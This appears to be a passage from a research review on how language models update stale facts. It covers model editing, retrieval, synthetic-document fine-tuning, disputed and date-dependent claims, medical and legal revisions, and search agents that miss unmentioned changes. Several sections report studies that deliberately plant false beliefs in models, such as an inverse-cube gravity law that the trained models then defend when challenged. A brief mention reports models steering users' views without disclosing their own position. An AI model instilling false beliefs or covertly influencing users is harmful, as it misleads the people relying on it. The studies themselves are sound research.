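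These collapses may be avoidable. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model scored 0.2750 on MMLU with the edits in one order and 0.5175 with them in another. It scored 0.5750 when Anand applied the edits in batches of 200. He mostly used the software's default settings, but for MEMIT and AlphaEdit he estimated which keys are common from a fifth of the usual text sample.

The study covers only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. On Mistral, the rise in risk-coverage area after gentle LoRA varied from 0.047 to 0.149 across three orderings of the edits. All three results were far above the noise control, so the effect probably isn't peculiar to Qwen, but its size is uncertain. Larger models, which Anand did not test, may have more room to absorb edits.

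### Which other beliefs should change?

These tests all assume that someone knows which answers an edit should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues that there is often no standard for deciding this. Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't specify which. A person would consider who said so and what else they themselves know. An editing method usually gets only a question and an answer, with no source, date or supporting evidence.

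Without a date, the edit "governor of Pennsylvania: Shapiro" also doesn't show whether to treat "Wolf" as a mistake or as outdated.

To have a definite standard for comparison, the researchers built a small artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. The researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of text about this world. They also gave the same data to a statistical model that follows Bayes' rule, and used it to calculate the correct probability of every fact after each edit.

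The edits worked every time. But when the Bayesian model changed its answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation, the edited language model agreed with it only 1% of the time. Answers about other people hardly changed. The edits would therefore have passed a locality test, even though they had too little effect on related answers. The language model was tiny and had no general reasoning ability, as the researchers acknowledge, so a larger one might do better.

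The conceptual objection is strongest for consequences that are only probable. When a consequence is certain, such as the new governor's power to veto bills, getting it wrong is still a failure.

Most benchmarks make the problem harder by inserting false facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that they usually replace a correct answer with a random one of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. Nobody can say what else would be true if London were the capital of France. A real change of governor has clear consequences and fits what the model learned in training. Shapiro was Pennsylvania's attorney general before he became governor, so an older model may already have learned that he was a state politician.

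This suggests real updates should be easier to absorb, and experiments with plausible and implausible facts support it. But *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* also cites earlier work showing that falsehoods are easier to insert than corrections to a model's mistakes. A benchmark of false facts could therefore underestimate how well an editor handles real changes of officeholder and overestimate how well it corrects fabricated answers.

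### Retrieval and further training

The simplest alternative to editing is to leave the weights unchanged and retrieve new facts from a store. In experiments by He and colleagues, retrieval beat the editing methods that change weights in every setting they tried. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval, because the store held exactly the facts needed for the tests, which a web search may not find.

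Retrieval also depends on the model's ability to use what it retrieves. In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) changed one fact and then tested models on questions that combine it with others, such as where two films were both shot. MeLLo, which keeps edits in an external memory, answered 39% correctly with GPT-4o-mini but only 4% with a small Qwen model. For the smaller models, methods that change weights tended to work better than external memory.

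Continued training can teach a model many facts at once, but it can damage existing knowledge unless the method protects it. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) inserted 100 false facts into Llama 3.1 8B. Training only on the edited facts helped the model answer related questions but damaged its other knowledge. Training only on unedited facts preserved other knowledge but carried over poorly to related questions. The paper's own method reached 85% accuracy on questions used in training and 75% on new questions whose answers followed from the edits.

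Models can also lose new facts when they are later trained on other ones. Davidson and colleagues trained their models on invented facts and then on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. After several rounds of updates, a model might therefore fail to name the new governor but still confirm the name when a user suggests it.

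*Synthetic document fine-tuning* tries to make a new fact hold more firmly. A developer has a model write thousands of varied documents, such as news stories and textbook pages, that all treat the fact as true, instead of repeating one sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 such documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special marker on each synthetic document, the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

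Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply the model held each belief. For example, after it learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they tested whether it used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and whether the belief affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the belief for four turns.

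AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often inserting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Beliefs instilled by training on synthetic documents usually carried over to related tasks and held up when challenged, and inside the model they resembled genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason.

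The edits worked well for plausible false events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival tour, but much less well for an implausible claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. The researchers also tested false claims about events after the model's cutoff. These most closely resemble real updates, but they are a weak test because the model often found them plausible before any training on them.

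A deeply held belief can become a problem if the fact will change again. The trained models often argued back when Claude pointed out contradictions, citing details from their synthetic documents. That is useful for a permanent fact, but a model that defends "Shapiro" just as firmly after his successor takes office would be harder to correct than one that had read his name in a search result. The documents could reduce this risk by stating when each governor's term began and describing the office as one that changes hands. Slocum and colleagues inserted single false facts, not a series of true ones, so their results don't show whether a model trained this way would accept the next governor.

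## How should a model judge claims that are disputed or true only at certain dates?

Most tests of self-evaluation ask a model for one number, the probability that its answer is right. That number suits a question with a single settled answer that the model may not know, but for other questions it leaves out information the reader needs. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of three claims.

The claim "The hot dog's sausage comes from Frankfurt" is disputed because Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the sausage's birthplace, and historians have not settled the matter. More searching probably won't bring the probability that the claim is true close to 0 or 100%, so a useful answer names both cities and the evidence for each.

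The claim that a tenant in Germany can object to a termination notice by email has been true only since January 1, 2025. Before then, the law required a signed letter. The claim is either true or false on any given day, so assigning it a 50% probability is wrong whatever the date. A useful answer gives the date of the change.

The claim "258 people have visited the International Space Station" is outdated. It was correct in May 2022, but the count had reached 279 by March 2024.

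Calibration doesn't expose the problem, since a model that always gave the tenancy claim a 50% probability would be perfectly calibrated on an even mix of questions about 2024 and 2025.

### Matching the answer to the disagreement

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently to different kinds of disagreement. They collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each, and expert annotators identified why the results differed. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, responded in a way that suited the cause of the disagreement. The same model also graded the responses, and it agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples.

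| Why the results differ | Suitable response | Ordinary prompt | Model first guesses the cause | Model receives the true cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Answer directly | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Several answers are right | Combine them | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Some pages are outdated or false | Give the current, correct answer | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| People disagree | Describe the views neutrally | 36% | 73% | 88% |

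On disputed questions, the unsuitable answers gave only one view or strongly favored one. On settled and changing questions, the model often hedged between answers when one was clearly better. Telling the model to hedge more would therefore improve its answers to disputed questions but worsen its answers to the others.

One answer to the space station question gave 258 visitors as of May 2022 and added that other sources put the number above 260, as if the sources disagreed. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and listed the older counts with their dates. That answer will stay true, and someone who reads it in 2026 can see that the count has probably risen. The date has to be when the count was right, since a page published in 2026 may repeat a figure from 2022.

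Models still often fail to identify why sources conflict. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 70% of the time with little reasoning and 67% with more. Eleven cheaper models, which choose among fixed options without writing text, scored between 50% and 67%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the cheaper models' choices, although a date is the clearest clue that a page is merely old.

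### Confidence and persuasion

If a model has read both sides of a dispute, its repeated answers might vary more, and this variation could serve as a warning. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this with *DYNAMICQA*, which uses edit counts as a sign of change. The dataset also contains 694 disputed questions, taken from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects in which one editor changed a word and another changed it back. Annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as a real dispute.

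Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across repeated answers, was an unreliable warning that a fact was disputed. It was somewhat higher on disputed facts than on fixed ones for Llama-2 (19.0 against 17.7 on the paper's scale) and Mistral (12.4 against 11.5), but no different for Qwen2.

The researchers then gave each model passages, some with the original answer and some with a plausible substitute. They counted how often the model switched to the answer in the passage.

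| Model | Fixed facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61% | 45% | 60% |

This is nearly the opposite of what a reader would want, because a passage that contradicts a fixed fact is usually false, while one that contradicts a changing fact may reflect a recent change. Uncertainty also did not show which answers a passage could shift. For Llama-2 on changing facts, the correlation between semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the size of the shift was 0.003.

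These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and many of the passages were altered copies. Augenstein (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that artificial passages exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Models rejected real web documents less often.

When two passages contradict each other, a model can report both. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) used 253 questions based on contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. In one example, the passages disagree about whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. An answer counted as correct if it gave both numbers, made the contradiction clear and favored neither.

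Llama 3 70B did best of five models, with 10% correct on the 48 questions that people graded. Most of the other answers gave only one number or favored one. An instruction to watch for contradictions raised its score to 44%, but mainly where the contradiction was obvious. When the model had to infer the contradiction, for example by subtracting deaths from passengers to get the number of survivors, it scored only 18%. With the same instruction, GPT-4's score rose from 6% to 10%.

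More recent models still write one-sided sentences. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote short reports on 100 contested subjects from conflicting documents. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51% of the claims had at least one document for them and at least one against. Detailed instructions to hedge and name sources lowered this only to 50%. This is partly because the measure splits "one study finds a benefit, another finds none" into two claims and may count both as one-sided.

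Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than a general instruction to weigh the evidence. On questions about common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues had each model check its first answer against ten search results, then answer again with a list of the conflicts it had found. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% under the general instruction. Among the answers with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose by only one point.

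### Should a model give its own verdict?

Models differ in whether they take sides and in which side they take. In *MillStone* (2025), a test on controversial issues, most models chose a side when asked to, while Claude Opus 4 often refused. Seven models nearly always answered that the United States should withdraw the penny, while Llama 3.1 8B always answered that it should keep it.

That variation is one reason for a model to describe a dispute and leave the verdict to the user, who would otherwise get a different opinion depending on which model they used. Another reason is that nobody can check a verdict about values against an outcome, so the model's confidence in it can't be calibrated. A model can be well or badly calibrated about a description of the dispute, because the description is true or false. For example, "Guaidó was the president of Venezuela in 2019" remains in dispute,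 but anyone can check whether "dozens of governments recognized Guaidó in 2019" is true.

However, giving two views equal space misleads the reader when nearly all the evidence supports one of them. A patient choosing a treatment needs to know which view the evidence supports. A model may also still influence the user when it withholds a verdict. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan and Fore (2026) gave six models 220 contested questions. On public policy, three models adopted and strengthened the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict.

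In the model that followed users' politics most closely, a probe could still identify the model's own position from its activations with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Pushing the activations toward the opposite position reversed the advice in two of the three open models. Yet 85% of responses that argued against the user's position never mentioned that the model had a position too. Pradhan and Fore object to this lack of disclosure, not to models having positions.

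The two sides disagree less once we separate disputes over evidence from disputes over values. If the dispute is over evidence, a model can describe each view and how strong its support is. If people accept the same evidence but differ over values, the model can explain which priorities lead to which answer. In both cases, a reader who asks for the model's own view should be able to tell it apart from the description.

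A model may have no evidence for or against a claim about a recent event. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried judging such claims by how they are written. GPT-4o-mini, answering as simulated American adults, rated the believability of 40 true and 240 invented claims about events after its training cutoff. On a scale of 1 to 7, it rated the true ones 0.77 points higher. Giving it a briefing on common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear, along with a reminder that persuasive writing can be true, widened the gap to 2.06 points.

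On claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported having no facts about, the briefing without the reminder halved the gap, from 0.88 to 0.44, because the model judged true claims less likely to be true. This method also can't catch outdated claims, since somebody probably wrote them plainly and truthfully at the time.

### Medicine: the evidence changes

Medical conclusions often change while the underlying facts stay the same. In 2011, a review of trials by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, found too little good research to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. The 2019 version concluded that they may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and comes with more resistant bacteria. The antibiotics need not have become more effective for the conclusion to change. Formal epistemologists call this kind of change a revision, because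 it concerns beliefs about the same world. They call it an update when the world itself has changed, as when a state gets a new governor.

The 2011 verdict still accurately describes the evidence available in 2011, so a careful answer gives the year of the review. It also shouldn't turn "not enough evidence" into 50%, because that number could equally describe a treatment that many good trials have tested with evenly mixed results.

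Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned Cochrane reviews from 2000 to early 2024 into a set of 16,501 questions called MedRevQA. Cochrane reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and the 512 whose verdict changed form a smaller set called MedChangeQA. Eight models had to judge from memory whether the evidence supported a treatment, refuted it or was insufficient.

On the 512 questions whose verdicts changed, the models gave the old verdict 32% to 41% of the time. A model choosing at random among three verdicts would give the old one 33% of the time, though Vladika and colleagues take the models' results as a sign that they rely on outdated knowledge. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, by 0.2 to 4.8 points on a combined measure of precision and recall. Llama 3.3 70B matched the new ones better, by 7.4 points. A tendency to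 favor or avoid "supported" could produce differences of this size, because "supported" is the new verdict for 221 questions and was the old one for only 152.

The full set gives better evidence that models favor older literature. Every year after 2016 had a lower average score than any year before 2016, although the models' training data ran into 2023. The titles of older reviews also appear more often than those of newer ones in OLMo 2's public training data. Fabre and colleagues gave a similar explanation for models' weak knowledge of recent coaches.

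Giving a model a document with the new guidance doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation along with evidence from the revised guideline. Nearly all the responses recognized the change, but many left out part of it.

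| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 80% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 92% | 78% |

Only 6% of Qwen3-4B's responses kept outdated advice. More often, a response left out a condition, such as which patients the new advice covers, or misstated how strongly the guideline recommends that advice. Two clinicians examined 144 incomplete responses and judged 61 of them clinically wrong.

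Telling Qwen3-4B to put the revised evidence first reduced outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3% of responses, but had no clear effect on whether the model included the whole change. An updated medical answer therefore needs the new verdict, its date, and the conditions that came with them.

### Law: an old answer can be the right one

The version of a statute that applies is usually the one in force when the events happened, so relying on the newest version can give the wrong answer. Suppose that on March 3, 2017, a German police officer ordered a blood sample from a driver who seemed drunk, without asking the judge who was available. The order was unlawful, but the same order would be lawful today because an exception for such traffic offenses took effect on August 24, 2017.

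*Asking For An Old Friend* uses 312 expert-checked legal questions about German law to test for two errors. *Post-cutoff staleness* means applying a rule that lawmakers replaced after the model's training cutoff, as in the question about the tenant's email. *Recency bias* means applying the current rule to events that an older one governs, as in the blood sample case. The table shows how often models reached the right outcome when a single provision decided the case.

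| Model | Law that applies | Built-in knowledge | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New, after the cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New, after the cutoff | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Old | 37% | 40% | 50% |

The first column of results overstates the models' knowledge, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. On the questions about new law, neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning from built-in knowledge. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of 115 times, but some of those refusals may have resulted from the prompt, which told models to rely only on the legal texts provided, when this condition provided none.

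The remedy that worked was a strict filter. A program finds the date in the question and removes every version of the law that was not in force on that day, so the model reads only what remains. It made no significant difference whether the system picked provisions by similarity to the question or the model chose them from the statute's table of contents. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter in a smaller test.

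Web search was less dependable. With search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones, while the other methods showed no significant difference. This suggests the recency bias comes mostly from what search engines return.

Filtering statutes by date doesn't remove every error. Some cases need an old version of one provision and the current version of another. In one such case, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The liability limit was €1 million then and is €1.5 million now, so only the older limit reduces the claim. On questions that combine provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 with filtered statutes reached the right outcome up to 79% of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct in only 37% of answers. The filter also needs a date in the question. Every test question had one, but a client's email may not.

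### When the record of changes has a gap

A date filter needs a record of what replaced what, and these records are rarely complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when a model checks another model's answer against a record with gaps. They used internet standards, which engineers publish as numbered documents called RFCs. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email. The publisher's index lists every replacement, so the right answers are known.

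In each of 48 cases where a new standard had replaced an old one, an answer cited the old standard for a date after the replacement. The judge received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but not the sentences that announced the replacement. Unlike the judge that Badshah and colleagues built, it couldn't search the web. An error counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason the answer was wrong.

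With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 the judges caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", marked as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
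|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer outdated citations when the incomplete record read "in force" or "no replacement recorded" than with no record. The drop with "in force" recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half, although 12 of the 24 replacements were in both halves. "No replacement recorded" was true, yet the judges still missed most of the outdated citations they had caught without a record, so the drop doesn't depend on a false statement. The judges treated the lack of a recorded replacement as evidence that nothing had changed, much as ChatGPT treated the absence of Maduro's capture from its training data.

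Most of the missed citations passed without comment. In a follow-up, the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24, so it had often detected the problem but had no suitable way to report it. GPT-5.5 used the option twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

The warning also brought back false alarms. Some newer standards amend an older one without replacing it, so citing the older one is still correct. The researchers tested 48 such citations.

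| Judge | False alarms with no record | "In force" | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other. The warning's value depends on how complete the record is. Suppose the record lists 90% of replacements, and Gemini checks 100 outdated citations and 100 correct citations of amended standards. At the rates in the tables, the warning would help Gemini catch about 9 more outdated citations but add 12 or 13 false alarms. Some of those alarms are defensible, because a few of the amendments introduce a new version of a protocol that a reader might prefer.

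The judges also seem to have relied on how similar the documents looked. Without a record, every false alarm involved two standards with nearly identical titles. Gemma caught only 2 of the 15 replacements that had different titles, and Claude caught 7. Contract amendments often look nothing like the original contract, so judges may do worse on them.

The judges handled dates well. When an answer correctly cited an old standard for a date before its replacement, three of them never objected and Claude objected to 3 of 48. Qwen 2.5 32B did worse in a pilot, where it caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the 48 that were right for their date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer passing the check, cut these wrong rejections to 5.

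## Do agents with search check for changes nobody mentioned?

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over several steps with tools such as web search. It can look up who governs Pennsylvania today, but it first has to identify this as a fact that may have changed. A question about the current governor makes that fairly obvious, but a request for a list of people to invite to a conference on state budgets does not. If the agent adds "Governor Tom Wolf" to the list, it treats him as still in office, and nothing in the request prompts it to check.

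### What makes a model search

Models with search use it less often when a question has no time cue, such as "recent" or "2025". In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models on 200 questions drawn from news articles of November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of those without one. Grok 4 Fast searched for 99% and 77%. The researchers sorted the questions by cue only after the experiment, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

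Mistral Small searched on 34% of questions with a cue and 2% of those without. On 90 of the 152 questions where it did not search, it chose "not enough information", even though it answered correctly 38 of the 39 times it did search. Apparently, a model can detect that it lacks an answer and still not search for one.

Some answers change even though the question sounds timeless. One example in *LLMLagBench* is whether a factory worker's blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter calls for action. The European Union adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. Llama 3.1 70B answered from outdated US standards that allow higher levels, without expressing doubt.

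Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 real user requests. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The developer's instructions explain only part of such differences. When GPT-5.3-chat received the instructions written for o4-mini, which had searched on 634 requests, it still searched on only 169.

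More searching did not reliably improve answers. When the models chose to search, searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29. The models scored higher on requests they answered without searching, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need search. This is weak evidence, because models would score higher on easy requests anyway, and the comparison doesn't include scores for the same requests when the models were forced to search.

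### Asking about Tony Hoare, and not asking

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether agents look for changes that a request doesn't mention. It has two questions about each change, one direct and one indirect. For example, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare died on March 5, 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive. In the indirect question, someone compiling an anthology on the history of programming languages wants veteran British computer scientists known for criticizing early design flaws to write a new foreword. Hoare would be an obvious choice if he were alive.

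An agent passes the indirect question if it does not recommend Hoare for the foreword, though it may mention him as a historical figure. An agent might also leave him out because it would have recommended other people anyway, so the researchers first asked each model every indirect question three times with search turned off. They kept a question for a model only if that model recommended the person all three times. Every change came after the models' reported cutoffs, so an agent with search that then leaves the person out has probably found the change.

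Some requests pass the filter by luck. If a model would recommend Hoare 80% of the time, the request has a 51% chance of passing (0.8³), and the model would still leave him out one time in five without having discovered any change. The agents therefore probably discovered somewhat fewer changes than their scores suggest. The filter also selects requests where one person stands out, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. For Claude Opus 4.7, only 935 of 10,390 questions about deaths passed.

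The changes were 2,078 deaths and 751 terms of office that ended, all between February and June 2026. Eight models answered up to 200 questions of each type, at low and high reasoning effort. For seven of the eight, low effort meant no reasoning before answering. Six models used their own provider's search tool, and all eight also ran in a shared setup with one search tool that recorded every query.

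With the providers' own tools, the median gap between direct and indirect accuracy on deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. On terms of office, it was 18.7 points at low effort and 15.0 at high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices routinely change hands. The table gives accuracy on deaths in the shared setup.

| Model | Low effort: direct | Low effort: indirect | High effort: direct | High effort: indirect |
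|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 26.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 35.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 99.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 73.5% | 31.0% | 100% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.5% | 66.5% | 100% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.5% | 78.5% | 100% | 78.5% |

(The eighth model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, often gave no final answer at low effort. At high effort it scored 100% and 78%.)

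The shared instructions gave the current date and the model's cutoff, and told the model to search first if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. A general reminder like this is evidently not enough. Every direct question was about someone who had died or left office, so the high scores on those questions don't show how often an agent would wrongly report that a living person had died.

### Four ways to miss a change

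The researchers sorted the failures in the shared setup by how far the agent got.

| Type of failure | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | Read about the change and ignored it | GLM-5.1 found a report of the quarterback Craig Morton's death, then recommended him for a museum exhibit |
| Ineffective explicit search | Asked about the person's status but found nothing conclusive | DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025" and found birthday celebrations for the car-parts maker, who died in February 2026 |
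| Indirect search | Made a search that might have revealed the change by chance | DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked whether the filmmaker Alexander Kluge was still active, and found his production company's recent work |
| No relevant search | Did not search, or searched only for other things | Qwen3.7-Max looked up David Hockney's iPad landscapes, then suggested commissioning a new one from him |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, the agent had run no relevant search in at least 75% of its failures on deaths. Failures on terms of office were more evenly spread across the four types. The user asks about a person's skills and reputation, so the agent looks those up, and old articles about Hockney's landscapes confirm that he is a good choice. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that leading agents did something similar on an established test of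 web research, mostly using the web to confirm answers they already had.

The Iskenderian search failed for a different reason. The agent searched for the right information but put 2025 in the query, although its instructions gave a date in 2026. That probably steered the search toward older pages. As with verb tense, a model can have the right date in its context and still write as if the date were earlier.

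More reasoning helped mainly by getting agents to search for the change. Between low and high effort, failures on questions about deaths in which the agent made no relevant search fell by an average of 28.9 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points. GPT-5.4 improved the most. At low effort, it made no search on 58.5% of a set of 200 questions shared by five of the models. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of its questions about deaths, with a median of 16 queries each, and its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 94.5%.

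Kimi K2.6 stayed at 78.5% because it already made relevant searches for most questions at low effort, so more reasoning could fix few questions without a relevant search. Claude Opus 4.7 still made no search for 23% of the questions about deaths at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time, close to the other models, so its weak score comes from how seldom it searched.

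### Finding the answer and still getting it wrong

When a question clearly requires search, the main difficulty becomes how the agent uses the results. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on 144 difficult questions about fast-changing topics. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without. Its true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because some reference answers had gone out of date.

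To find where each failure occurred, the researchers checked whether the agent's searches had returned the evidence it needed. They then had the model answer again, first from only the correct sources and then with the other pages added. If it failed only with the other pages added, those pages had caused the failure.

Among GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, 88.9% involved a mistake in using the evidence and 27.8% involved a poor query or missing results, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The published percentages and significance tests are consistent with a review of only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the percentages are rough. Still, the pattern is nearly the reverse of the results on deaths, where most agents that failed had never looked for the change.

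Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents to see which ones misled it.

| Documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct sources only | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With republished old claims and invented ones as well | 43.1% |
| The same documents with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

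Outdated pages did the least harm, since a model can often avoid them by choosing the newest document. This fails when, for example, a newer page gives a US record but the question asks for the world record. The last two scores rose to 57.6% and 43.1% when a model first discarded documents that were irrelevant or unreliable, or that did not meet the question's requirements, but this filtering did not help with the milder mixtures.

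Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this experiment or the one on deaths with newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.4 improved when it reasoned more, which suggests that newer models could do much better on deaths, at least when they have time to reason.

### Which assumptions deserve a check?

Phukan and colleagues expect that telling the agent to verify everything its answer relies on would help, though they did not test this. The agent would still have to identify its unstated assumptions before it could check them, such as the assumption that every possible speaker it lists is alive. It would have to do this for each candidate, and again for a replacement whenever one fails.

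A cheaper approach is to check only where it pays. *ToolGate* (2026) traces the principle to work by Howard in 1966 on the value of information, which holds that an agent should seek evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. For a single assumption, the rule is:

check if p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the assumption has become false, L is the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c is the cost of checking, including the user's time. Suppose a search costs 2 cents. This figure and the others below are invented.

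| Assumption | Chance it has become false | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A football coach named in a joke still has the job | 45% | 4 cents | 1.8 cents | No |
| A scientist whom the user will invite to speak is alive | 2% | $20 | 40 cents | Yes |
| The city hosting the event still exists | 0.0001% | $20 | 0.002 cents | No |

The coach is far more likely to have changed than the scientist is to have died, but only the scientist is worth checking. A check is worthwhile when the chance of a change is greater than the effort of checking divided by the harm of an error, which is 0.1% for the scientist. An agent that checked only facts that change often would skip this check, which may be what happened with the deaths in the experiment.

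Small risks also add up. If each of the 20 stops in a travel plan has a 1% chance of being closed, the chance that at least one is closed is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

An agent can get p for many facts from the change-rate formula or a signal inside the model. For deaths, a person's own history doesn't help, because a person dies only once. The agent would need death rates by age, which would put a scientist in his nineties, like Hoare, near the top of the list.

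The simple rule assumes that a check always gives the right result. If it doesn't, the expected gain is:

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

where d is the chance that the check reveals a real change, f is the chance that it wrongly suggests one, and M is the cost of dropping a good answer. For the scientist, take d as 80%, f as 1% and M as $5. The gain is 32 − 4.9 − 2, or about 25 cents. If f rises to 10%, the check loses about 19 cents on average, because nearly all the people it covers are alive.

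Searching sometimes makes answers worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models describe people and things that real users had asked about, with and without search. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, requiring a search improved 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling but worsened 32% of those that had been good. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% with an outside search tool and 48.6% with no search.

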